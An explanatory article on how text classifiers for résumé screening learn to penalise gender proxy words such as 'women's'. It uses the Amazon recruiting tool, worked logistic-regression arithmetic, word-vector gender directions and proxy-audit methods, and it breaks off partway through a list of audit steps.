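# Proxy words for gender in text classifiers: how a model learns to penalise "women's", and what removing the word fixes

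## The Amazon résumé tool and the basic terms

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text a category or a score, such as "interview" or "reject" for a job application. Developers usually train one on many past texts and their outcomes, and it learns which words went with which outcome. Such a model can give people lower scores for words associated with gender, such as "women's" or the name of an all-women's college, even if the training data doesn't list anyone's gender. These are called proxy words. They can matter wherever software scores texts about people, but most of the evidence concerns résumé screening, as does the incident that made the problem widely known.

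### What happened at Amazon

Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. They said Amazon began building programs in 2014 to review job applicants' résumés, with a team in its Edinburgh engineering hub that grew to around a dozen people. The software was meant to crawl the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. One source said that people at the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those.

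The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. Skills that most IT applicants listed, such as knowing particular programming languages, counted for little in the ratings. This is to be expected, because a skill that appears on nearly every résumé does little to distinguish applicants. The models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", though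 only one of Dastin's five sources reported this.

Amazon then edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally. The insiders thought this was not enough, because the models might still find other ways of sorting candidates that could prove discriminatory. They had reason to worry, since 500 models with 50,000 terms each make 25 million pairs of model and term, and an engineer would have no obvious reason to suspect a word like "executed". The executives eventually lost hope for the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

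Gender bias was not the only reason Amazon dropped the tool. The data behind the models also had problems, and the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. A tool with almost random results can still be biased, because random error pushes some ratings up and others down, while a penalty on "women's" pushes down the rating of every résumé with that word. As far as anyone has reported, the tool didn't work, so the case should not be read as a company giving up a working tool because it was unfair.

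Accounts differ on whether the tool ever affected a real applicant. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Arab News, 2018) carries an early version of the Reuters story, in which Amazon declined to comment on the tool. The later version includes a statement from the company that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. Both accounts can be true if "evaluate" means a formal assessment, but seeing a list of five-star candidates would still help a recruiter decide whom to read first.

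A source at Amazon gave the technology news site The Verge a milder account, in which the company only ever ran the program in trials, dropped it for several reasons and eventually fixed the gender problem. By "fixed", the source may have meant only that the engineers neutralised the terms they knew about, which Dastin's sources also reported. Those sources doubted that this removed all gender bias, and neither side has published a test that would show whether it did.

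### What Amazon has not made public

Retellings of this famous case often include technical details that nobody has disclosed. Neither Amazon nor Dastin's sources have said publicly what outcome the models learned to predict, what type of model the team used, how large the penalties were or how the engineers found them.

The missing outcome matters most. Dastin writes that the models learned from résumés submitted to the company. Goodman (2018) gives a different account in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published two days after the Reuters story. According to Goodman, the software received data about the résumés of engineers already working at Amazon, and the danger lay in using it to find similar résumés.

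These would be two different kinds of model. A model trained on all applicants and their outcomes compares the successful with the unsuccessful. It will penalise "women's" if the word is associated with the worse outcome, which a shortage of women among the applicants does not by itself cause. A model trained only on the résumés of existing staff has no unsuccessful applicants to learn from, so it can only measure how closely a new résumé resembles those. "Women's" could then lower a score because few engineers on the staff had the word on their résumés. Dastin's version is closer to the people involved and is probably the better guide, but he doesn't say whether the models also had hiring decisions, interview results or any other data to go with the résumés.

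The type of model is just as uncertain. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* says Amazon removed "negative weights" from the words, which would suggest a simple model with one adjustable number per word, but the item is a summary of Dastin's report, and Dastin never mentions weights. The word "women's" may have lowered an applicant's rating by a tenth of a star or by two whole stars. The engineers may have found the penalty by reading through a list of terms, or by noticing that women's ratings were low and working backwards.

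### The terms, on an invented résumé

Since the inside of Amazon's system is unknown, an invented case has to serve for the vocabulary. Suppose that a firm screens applications for a programming job, and that this one arrives:

> Maria Keller, software developer. Degree in computer science, Larkmoor College. Captain of the women's chess club. Built a payroll system in Java. Helped new colleagues settle in.

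Larkmoor, which is also invented, admits only women. The firm's text classifier labels each résumé "interview" or "reject". Software first splits the résumé into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes. "Java" would be one token, but "women's" might be one token or two ("women" and "'s"), depending on the software. This can determine whether an engineer who searches for "women's" finds anything.

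The firm trained its classifier on old applications. Each application had a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. Here the label recorded whether the firm had invited the applicant to an interview. The classifier therefore predicts whom the firm used to invite, and those are not necessarily the people who would have done the job well.

In the simplest kind of classifier, a linear model, every token has a weight, a number by which its presence raises or lowers the score. Training sets the weights from the labels. The model begins from a fixed starting value and adds the weight of each token it finds. Suppose that the firm's model has these:

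| Item | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.4 |
| Java | +0.9 |
| built | +0.3 |
| captain | +0.2 |
| women's | −0.8 |
| Larkmoor | −0.5 |
| helped | −0.2 |
| all other words | 0 |

The sum is −0.5. In logistic regression, a common linear method, this sum is the predicted log-odds of the outcome, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the outcome's probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −0.5 to about 38%. If the firm interviews only applicants above 50%, it rejects Maria Keller. If the weight of "women's" were zero, her probability would be 57% and she would get an interview. If the weight of "Larkmoor" were also zero, her probability would be 69%.

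Her first name is an explicit gender indicator, a term that covers names, pronouns and titles that state or nearly state a person's gender, such as "Maria", "she" or "Ms". Her name has no effect in this example because the firm has set its software to skip names. "Women's" and "Larkmoor" are proxy words. A proxy word is a word, phrase or institution name that both correlates with gender and changes the model's output. If training had left "Larkmoor" with a weight of zero, it would not be a proxy word for this model, even though a human reader could still infer a good deal about the applicant from it.

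Although "women's" contains the word "women", it counts as a proxy because on a résumé it usually describes a club, a team or a college rather than the applicant. A man who coached the women's rowing team would lose the same 0.8.

"Helped" is a less obvious case. If women among this firm's applicants use the word more often than men do, it is also a proxy, though a weak one, and it would survive an edit like Amazon's. With "women's" and "Larkmoor" both neutral, "helped" still keeps the applicant at 69% instead of 73%. Proxies can also work by giving credit. If a model rewards "executed", as Amazon's reportedly did, an applicant who wrote "carried out" for the same work misses the bonus, and nothing on her résumé shows it. If women use the rewarded verb less often than men, their scores fall behind as a group.

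A word can meet this definition even when the firm has a good reason to count it. "Java" changes the score and may also be more common on men's résumés, so it may well be a proxy word, but it is relevant to a programming job. Being a proxy word is a statistical fact about a word and a model, but whether the model should respond to that word depends on what the job requires.

Finding proxy words is harder in practice than the table suggests. Many current screening tools use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can act as text classifiers when asked to rate a résumé. The same terms apply to these models, but the models have no list with one weight for each word, and the effect of "women's" can change with the words around it.

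### Revealing gender, using it and unequal outcomes

Cases like Amazon's raise three questions that people tend to confuse: whether a text reveals gender, whether the model uses that information, and whether women and men get different results. Each question needs its own test, and answering one does not answer the others.

Dastin's account of the Amazon case is mainly evidence that the models used proxies for gender, since they responded to "women's" and to two college names. Nobody has published how well the rest of a résumé predicted an applicant's gender, or how women's star ratings compared with men's overall.

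A more recent experiment covers all three. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the plan in advance for a group at Bocconi University in Milan. Language models would write résumés and then screen them, and the researchers would tell the models that the applicant was a woman, that the applicant was a man, or nothing about gender. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 as *Automating inequality?*. In the main experiment, six language models wrote 35,280 résumés across 98 occupations.

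The group removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate classifier to guess which gender each résumé was for. It was right 81% of the time, Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The language models had more often described the women as friendly and ready to help colleagues. Recoverability is how well gender can be predicted from a text after some words are removed, and 81% is high when random guessing should be right about half the time. But software wrote these résumés to order, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, and the figure does not show how often an employer could correctly guess a real applicant's gender.

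Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, reported even higher figures in Singapore, where they added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to otherwise identical résumés without names. Language models inferred gender with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980. (F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) But the researchers deliberately chose markers from common stereotypes, such as custom-built PCs for men and pastry baking for women, so high scores were almost guaranteed. The scores show that the models can detect such cues when they are present, but they are a poor estimate of how many an ordinary résumé contains.

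A text can reveal gender even if the model scoring it doesn't use that information. Maria Keller's résumé would reveal her gender just as clearly if the firm's classifier gave weight only to "Java". Testing whether a model uses a cue means changing the cue, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the score changes. The Bocconi group did this by switching the stated gender on an otherwise identical résumé, and Antipov reports that the language models could then rate the same document differently. Proxies in the text, namely the wording the models had used for women and men, also affected the ratings separately from this explicit indicator.

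In the Bocconi experiment, the gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero when averaged over all occupations. But in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass a simulated first screening, and in occupations where they hold more than 80%, women scored higher. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School thinks this may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. In an expert comment published in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he argues that the two effects cancel, so a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

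A classifier can also produce unequal outcomes without using a word like "women's". If the men who apply to a firm have more Java experience than the women, a classifier that scores only Java experience will select men at a higher rate. An auditor who saw only the selection rates could not tell that classifier from one that penalises résumés for mentioning a women's chess club.

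## How a classifier learns a penalty for "women's"

A classifier can learn a penalty for "women's" just by fitting a formula to past decisions that went worse for women. The arithmetic for logistic regression is short enough to do by hand, and many neural classifiers use the same calculation as their final step.

### Logistic regression on words

Maria Keller's score was a starting value plus the weights of the words on her résumé. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the general formula for such a sum:

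log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is the starting value, also called the intercept or bias term (this "bias" is unrelated to discrimination). Each w is a word's weight, and each x is 1 if the résumé contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. If z is the whole sum, the predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training sets b and the weights. For every past applicant, the program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The loss is −ln p if the firm hired the person and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses. The program then adjusts b and the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss.

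The penalty comes from a condition that the weights satisfy when no further training step reduces the loss. For any given word, the predicted probabilities of the résumés that contain it add up to the number of those applicants whom the firm hired. If the total were higher, a lower weight for the word would reduce the loss, so training would not have finished.

### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied to a firm, and the two groups were equally skilled. The firm hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. The word "women's" appeared on 20% of the women's résumés and 0.5% of the men's, such as those of men who coached a women's team. Within each gender, applicants with the word on their résumés were hired at the same rate as those without it.

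| | Applicants | Hired | With "women's" | With "women's" and hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8,000 | 800 | 40 | 4 |
| Women | 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 900 | 440 | 24 |

If a classifier's only input is whether "women's" is on the résumé, a weight of zero would make it give every applicant a 9% probability of being hired, which is the firm's overall hiring rate. That would come to about 40 predicted hires among the 440 résumés with the word, but the firm hired only 24 of those applicants. Training therefore lowers the weight until the predicted probabilities for those résumés add up to 24.

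After training, the classifier gives a probability of 5.5% to résumés with the word (24 of 440) and 9.2% to those without it (876 of 9,560). The odds are 24 to 416 with the word and 876 to 8,684 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.57, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −0.56, is the weight of "women's". The starting value b is −2.29.

The predictions match the firm's records exactly, but the weight on "women's" is misleading because the word didn't influence any decision. The weight reflects who uses the word. Women wrote 91% of the résumés that contain it and 17% of those that don't, so it is a rough indicator of gender.

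The detector makes mistakes in both directions. The 40 men with the word had a 10% chance of a job at this firm, but the classifier predicts 5.5%. The 1,600 women without it had a 5% chance, but the classifier predicts 9.2%. The average prediction is 9.1% for men and 8.4% for women, so the classifier reproduces only about a seventh of the firm's five-point gap. But the whole penalty falls on people who mention something such as a women's chess club. An auditor who compared only the averages could easily miss a large penalty for one woman in five.

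### The missing variable

The classifier can also be given each applicant's gender, as a feature that is 1 for women and 0 for men. The odds of a job were 1 to 9 for men and 1 to 19 for women, so training sets b to −2.20, the logarithm of 1/9, and the weight on the gender feature, or female coefficient, to about −0.75, the logarithm of 9/19. With these values the classifier predicts 20 hires among the 400 women with the word and 4 among the 40 men with it. The total of 24 matches the actual number of hires in this group, so the weight on "women's" is zero.

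Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks a factor that matters to the outcome, inputs correlated with it absorb part of its effect. The firm's hiring gap between men and women was 5 percentage points, and the share of women was 74 points higher among résumés with the word than among those without it. Multiplying 5 points by 0.74 gives 3.7 points, the difference between 9.2% and 5.5%. The penalty would disappear if the firm hired men and women at the same rate or if both used the word equally often.

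*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys definitions of a proxy. To apply one of them, an auditor trains the model with and without the protected attribute, here gender, and compares the suspect word's weight in the two versions. If the weight shrinks when the model has gender as an input, the word was standing in for gender. If it hardly changes, the model uses the word for some other reason. Tschantz traces the idea back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The auditor needs to know the applicants' gender, which firms may not have recorded.

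The female coefficient of −0.75 measures discrimination in this example only because the example says that the men and women were equally skilled. Real records are rarely so tidy. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception" in statistical tests for discrimination, since nobody can measure everything relevant to a decision. If the men at a real firm had more experience and the data left experience out, the female coefficient would absorb that difference too. Adding gender can therefore show that a word stood in for it, but not why women did worse. (Some researchers also propose training with gender included as a remedy, which is a different use of the same step.)

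### A shortage of women does not explain the penalty

The classifier learns a penalty for "women's" because applicants with the word were hired at a lower rate, not because most of the training résumés came from men, as people often say. If the firm in the example hired 10% of the 8,000 men and 10% of the 2,000 women, it would hire 44 of the 440 applicants with "women's" on their résumés and 956 of the 9,560 without it. Both rates are 10%, so the word's weight would be zero, even though men would still outnumber women four to one.

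Balancing the number of men and women in the pool doesn't remove the penalty. With 5,000 of each and the original hiring rates of 10% for men and 5% for women, the weight of "women's" is still −0.45. The gender ratio only changes how strongly the word is associated with the outcome.

An experiment in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) supports this. The researchers used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 artificial applicant profiles with equal numbers of men and women. Each profile has a fair suitability score and a second score that the dataset's makers deliberately biased by gender. The researchers trained neural models on the biased scores, using nine ways of turning the biographies into numbers, and compared the results with the fair scores.

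The researchers looked at the 100 best applicants in the test set by fair score. The models put 90% to 98% of the men in that group into their own top 100, but only 35% to 47% of the women. Each model's top 100 contained between 19 and 25 women, even though the researchers had taken fairness into account when choosing between versions of each model. The biographies included names and pronouns, so the models didn't need proxy words to identify women. But the experiment shows that biased labels are enough to produce a large gap when the numbers of men and women are equal.

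A shortage of women can still do harm in other ways. It leaves fewer examples of the words they use, which makes the weights of those words less reliable. It can also matter a great deal when a firm takes its good and bad examples from different groups of people.

### Three sources of the penalty

In the worked example, the penalty comes from past decisions that were biased against women. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, likewise warn that a model trained on a gender-biased recruiter's decisions will learn from irrelevant signs of gender, such as hobbies and writing style. Making the model more accurate doesn't solve this, because accuracy here means agreement with the recruiter's decisions.

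Recruiters may also have reacted to the word itself. Suppose the firm hired 5% of applicants with "women's" on their résumés and 10% of those without it, regardless of gender, perhaps because its recruiters thought women's clubs unserious. The word's weight is then −0.75. Adding gender to the model doesn't change that weight, and the female coefficient is zero. A man who had coached a women's team was also at a disadvantage at this firm. Prejudice against women could still be behind the reaction, for instance if the recruiters saw résumés without names and took the word as a sign that the applicant was a woman. Women whose résumés didn't include the word would then have avoided that prejudice.

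The penalty can also arise without any unfair decision, if the positive and negative examples come from pools with different shares of women. Suppose a firm uses the résumés of its 2,000 engineers, 10% of them women, as positive examples. For negative examples, it collects 10,000 résumés from the web, half of them women's. If men and women use the word "women's" at the same rates as before, it appears on 49 of the 2,000 staff résumés (2.5%) and 1,025 of the 10,000 web résumés (10.3%). A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart gives the word a weight of −1.51, nearly three times the penalty that came from biased hiring. If women made up 10% of the web résumés too, the weight would be zero.

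| Invented training data | Weight of "women's", gender left out | Weight of "women's", gender included | Female coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of men and 5% of women hired | −0.56 | 0 | −0.75 |
| The same rates, but equal numbers of men and women | −0.45 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 10% of everyone hired | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% hired if the word appears, otherwise 10% | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Staff (10% women) against web résumés (50% women) | −1.51 | 0 | −2.20 |

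Including gender as a variable distinguishes a reaction to the word from biased hiring and mismatched pools, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. In both cases, the word's weight drops to zero and the female coefficient is negative, so telling them apart requires knowing how the firm put its training data together.

Outsiders can't do that for Amazon's tool, because the company has not disclosed its labels. *The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) gives an account of the case similar to Goodman's and attributes the penalty to "stark differences between candidate pools". That is plausible, but the public record fits biased hiring decisions just as well. These explanations call for different repairs. A firm with mismatched pools could draw its negative examples from a comparable group, whereas a firm with biased decisions would need better labels.

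### How weak words add up

On its own, "women's" carried only a seventh of the firm's gender gap into the predictions. Real résumés contain many more words that women and men use at different rates. Suppose a word appears on 30% of women's résumés and 20% of men's. Seeing it multiplies the odds that the applicant is a woman by only 1.5. But five such words, if they occur independently within each gender, multiply the odds by 7.6. If one applicant in five is a woman, an applicant who uses all five words has a 65% chance of being a woman.

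Minot and colleagues found many differences of this kind in more than 200 million US résumés, using the applicants' inferred gender. Among software developers, women more often used "requirements", "cases" and "tests", and men more often used "embedded" and "hardware". Minot and colleagues think this is because more women work in quality assurance and more men work close to the hardware. A firm hiring for embedded systems has a good reason to look for "embedded". If it also hired too few women in the past, the weight its classifier learns for the word can mix this legitimate preference with the omitted effect of gender, and the two can't be separated by looking at the weight alone.

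A search for proxies therefore can't stop at single words. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy in a way that covers combinations. They take a linear model, with output β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, and let an auditor keep any fraction α between 0 and 1 of each term. The result, α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, is what they call a component of the model. A component is a proxy if it passes two tests:

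- Its squared correlation with the protected attribute is above a chosen threshold. They call this its association.
- Its variance, divided by the variance of the model's output, is above another threshold. They call this its influence.

In their example, neither of two inputs is a proxy alone, because the first is influential but not closely enough associated with the attribute, and the second is closely associated but has too little influence. However, 70% of the first term plus all of the second passes both tests. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the squared correlation between "women's" and gender is 0.145, which equals the fraction of the hiring gap that the classifier kept. That fraction would rise as more words made gender easier to infer.

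The method was designed for linear regression, but the log-odds in logistic regression are also a linear sum, so the same reasoning applies to them before the model converts them to a probability. The auditor has to choose both thresholds, and the results range from no proxies when the thresholds are strict to proxies nearly everywhere when they are loose.

### Rare words and regularisation

"Women's" was on 440 résumés, but the name of a small women's college might be on only ten, which is too few for a reliable weight. Suppose that ten graduates of Larkmoor, the invented college from Maria Keller's résumé, applied to the firm, and that each had the usual 5% chance for a woman of being hired. There is a 60% chance that the firm would hire none of them. Training would then lower the weight of "Larkmoor" without limit, because each reduction brings the predictions closer to zero hires. A single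 hire would instead make the weight positive, at about +0.12, and two hires would raise it to +0.93.

Developers deal with this through regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The most common kind, L2 regularisation or ridge, adds a term proportional to the square of each weight. In the table below, this term is λw²/2, where the developer chooses λ, and the loss is summed over all 10,000 applicants. Each column is a separate model with one word.

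| Strength of the charge | "women's", 24 of 440 hired | "Larkmoor", 0 of 10 hired |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.56 | no finite value |
| λ = 1 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| λ = 10 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

The weight of "women's" changes little between the two regularisation settings, because 440 résumés provide enough evidence to outweigh the regularisation. "Larkmoor" has only ten résumés as evidence, so its penalty is about the same as that of "women's" under the weaker setting and almost zero under the stronger one. A setting that developers usually choose for accuracy, without considering the college, can therefore determine whether Larkmoor graduates lose a noticeable part of their score.

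L1 regularisation, or lasso, instead penalises each weight in proportion to its absolute size. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so the model uses fewer words. When several words carry nearly the same information, lasso may keep one and drop the rest. Tschantz gives the extreme case of two inputs that are always identical. Ridge splits the weight equally between them, while lasso may give either one a weight of zero, and the choice can be unstable.

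Both methods can mislead an engineer who reads the weights to look for bias. Under L1, "sorority" may have a weight of zero only because "women's" already carries the penalty, and a slightly different sample of applicants could reverse this. Under L2, the penalty may be spread over ten related words, none with a weight large enough to look alarming.

Researchers handle this in several ways. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés written by language models, repeated its lasso 30 times and reported how often each word was selected, to distinguish stable choices from accidental ones. Parasurama and Sedoc used elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used lasso to find the words in job advertisements that were associated with a language model's preference for women, after dropping words that appeared in fewer than ten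 documents. A similar rule for résumés would remove the names of the smallest colleges, so the classifier could not penalise those names separately.

With enough data, though, even a fairly rare name can become informative. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a neural model to predict gender from the résumés of 709,000 applicants to eight US technology firms, after removing the applicants' names, hobbies and a list of gendered words that included "womens" and "sorority". "Wellesley", a women's college, was among the 20 words that pointed most strongly to a woman. So were "gamma", "omega" and "zeta", Greek letters that American sororities use in their names. The model predicted gender, not hiring, so this doesn't show a penalty. But a screening model trained on biased decisions could have used the same words.

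### From word lists to word vectors

A model with one weight per word has no weight for words outside its training data. If no past applicant mentioned a sorority, the word "sorority" can't lower anyone's score. Neural models don't have this limit, because they represent each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Software learns these vectors from large collections of ordinary text, such as news articles, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Women's", "sorority" and the name of a women's college should therefore have fairly similar vectors.

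The simplest classifier of this kind averages the vectors of all the words in a résumé and runs logistic regression on the average. It learns 300 weights, one for each position in the vector, instead of one for each word. Any word with a vector can therefore affect the score, including words that no past applicant used.

Suppose that one training step lowers the contribution of "women's" by 0.10. The step moves the 300 weights away from the word's vector, which also changes the contribution of every other word. If all vectors have the same length, each change is proportional to the cosine between the two words' vectors, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If "sorority" has a cosine of 0.6 with "women's", it loses 0.06. "Larkmoor", at 0.5, loses 0.05, and "Java", at 0.05, loses 0.005. Over thousands of steps, the firm's bias against women who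 wrote "women's" leads the model to penalise words that its recruiters never saw.

*How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial from ConceptNet, shows the spread in a working model. ConceptNet, which publishes its own word vectors, trained a logistic classifier on the vectors of words from a standard list of positive and negative terms. The classifier correctly classified 95% of the words it hadn't seen. ConceptNet then scored sentences by averaging the log-odds the classifier gave their words. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. A suggestion to get Italian food scored 2.04, and the same suggestion with Mexican food got 0.39.

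The training list was meant to contain opinion words, not names or cuisines, so the differences came from the vectors. Adding 800 neutral words to the training data made little difference. This is a route to bias that the example with 10,000 applicants lacks. Even if a firm's hiring labels were perfectly fair, the vectors would bring in associations from whatever text they came from. (Language models can rate résumés without ever having seen a hiring label, so for them such associations matter even more.)

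### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) gave the classic account of gender in word vectors in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied word2vec, a set of 300-number vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Researchers already knew that subtracting one vector from another could capture a relationship. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

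A single pair of words is unreliable, since "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. They therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the difference between the two word vectors in each pair. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, they found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, and they called it the gender direction. The cosine between a word's vector and this direction measures how strongly the word is associated with one gender.

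Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were among the occupations nearest the female end when projected onto the difference between "she" and "he". Maestro, skipper and captain were near the male end. Across 327 occupations, the average lean was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so a typical occupation leans only slightly, unlike the examples above.

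They also described indirect bias, which is closer to what happens on a résumé. The vector for "receptionist" is nearer to "softball" than to "football", though none of these words refers to gender. They measured how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender by splitting each vector into a part along the gender direction and a remainder, then comparing the similarity of the full vectors with that of the remainders. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", and about none of it between "softball" and "pitcher". A classifier that had learned to mark down softball players would probably mark down former receptionists a little as well.

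Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender direction from every word that ought to be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gender information remains after this. They took the 5,000 words that originally leaned most strongly towards either gender, trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 of them, and used it to predict the lean of the other 4,000. It was right 98% of the time with the original vectors and 89% after the subtraction. "Nurse" had moved away from words like "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

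Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They name a résumé classifier as the kind of system at risk, since it could learn from some stereotyped words and generalise to others. Their test used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, and milder ones would be harder to classify. That limitation does little to reduce the concern about proxy words like "women's", which are strongly gendered.

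Word frequency also skews measurements along the gender direction. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that in GloVe, another widely used set of vectors, the 3,000 or so most frequent words tend to lean male and less frequent words lean female on average. A small college's name might therefore seem to lean female partly because it is rare, and an engineer who relied on this measure to find proxy words could flag some harmless ones.

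### Vectors that depend on context

Word2vec and GloVe give "captain" the same vector in "captain of the women's chess club" as in "captain of a cargo ship". Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, compute a new vector for each token in every layer, based on the words around it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that how a transformer represents a feature such as gender depends on the layer, and that later layers hold more abstract information gathered from a longer stretch of text. The vector for "captain" can therefore carry some of the meaning of "women's", which appears a few words later. Even if the classifier's last step gave no weight to the vector for "women's", the word could still lower the score through the vector for "captain".

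Newer models may not have a single gender direction either. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested a language model on messages with wording typical of women or of men, each ending with a woman's or a man's name. Simple logistic classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors identified the type of wording with 99% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 72%. The two kinds of information lay in largely separate directions, so removing the direction for names would leave most of the information about wording.

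The gap between 99% and 72% probably understates how much information about names the model encodes. The classifiers used an average over all the tokens in a message, and a name is only one or two of those, while the wording runs through the whole text. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the model's answers depend on the wording. But a hiring model built on such vectors would have plenty of gendered style to learn from, even if a résumé included no name and mentioned no women's club.

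## Finding proxy words by feature attribution

An engineer who suspects that a résumé classifier penalises gendered words has to find those words among thousands. Feature attribution methods help by dividing the model's output among the words of its input, giving each word a positive or negative share. Attribution alone can't identify a proxy word, though, because many words that lower a score have nothing to do with gender.

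### Association and influence

Yeom and colleagues adapted their two proxy tests, association and influence, from *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), which applies them to classifiers. In the 2017 paper, the auditor tests intermediate results in the model's calculation, and influence is the probability that the decision changes when the auditor replaces one person's result with that of another person chosen at random.

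For linear models, Yeom and colleagues replaced this probability with their ratio of variances. In the example with 10,000 applicants, "women's" is the model's only input, so its influence is 1. Whether it counts as a proxy therefore depends only on the threshold for association.

Comparing average scores cannot replace these tests. Yeom and colleagues imagine someone repairing a racially biased policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The other members keep their inflated scores. A hiring model could likewise offset its penalty for "women's" with a bonus for "netball", but it would still penalise a women's chess club captain who doesn't mention netball.

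### Searching a linear model for proxies

A linear model has infinitely many components, because an auditor can keep any fraction of each term. Yeom and colleagues therefore treat the search as an optimisation problem. The auditor sets a minimum association, and a program looks for the fractions that give the most influential component above that minimum. If even this component has too little influence, the model contains no proxy.

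Geometrically, each variable is an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. Components that are strongly enough associated with the protected attribute lie inside a cone around its arrow, or around the opposite arrow if the correlation is negative. The program searches for the longest arrow in the cone.

The exact problem is not convex, so a solver can fail to find the best answer. Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version that solvers handle efficiently. It overestimates influence, so it can produce false positives, but when it finds no proxy, there is none.

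Business necessity may justify some inputs, such as "Java" for a programming job. The auditor can exempt one such input. A proxy is then acceptable if it is no longer a proxy once the exempt input is removed, and if its association with the protected attribute is not much higher than that of the exempt input alone. Without the second condition, exempting "Java" could also allow a combination of words that reveals gender far better than "Java" does.

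Yeom and colleagues tried the search on two law-enforcement datasets. One came from the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The researchers had no access to the model, so they trained a linear copy on its eight inputs, and the copy explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. Across 290,085 people, the maximum influence was 0.23 among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, but below 0.01 among those whose association was at least 0.05. When the researchers exempted gang membership, no remaining component had an association above 0.033.

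The other model predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The single input most closely tied to race had an association with it of 0.73. A component that combined 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one input made little difference, because others contained nearly the same information. A résumé model with thousands of words is probably more like this model than the Chicago one.

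### Crossing two lists of words

A proxy made of 58 inputs is hard to act on, and one made of fractions of 5,000 words would be harder still. The same two tests suggest a simpler procedure that produces a list of words:

1. Collect résumés from applicants who have stated their gender, remove names and pronouns, and train a second model to predict gender from the remaining text. Rank the words by how much they move its predictions.
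2. Rank the words by how much they move the hiring model's score.
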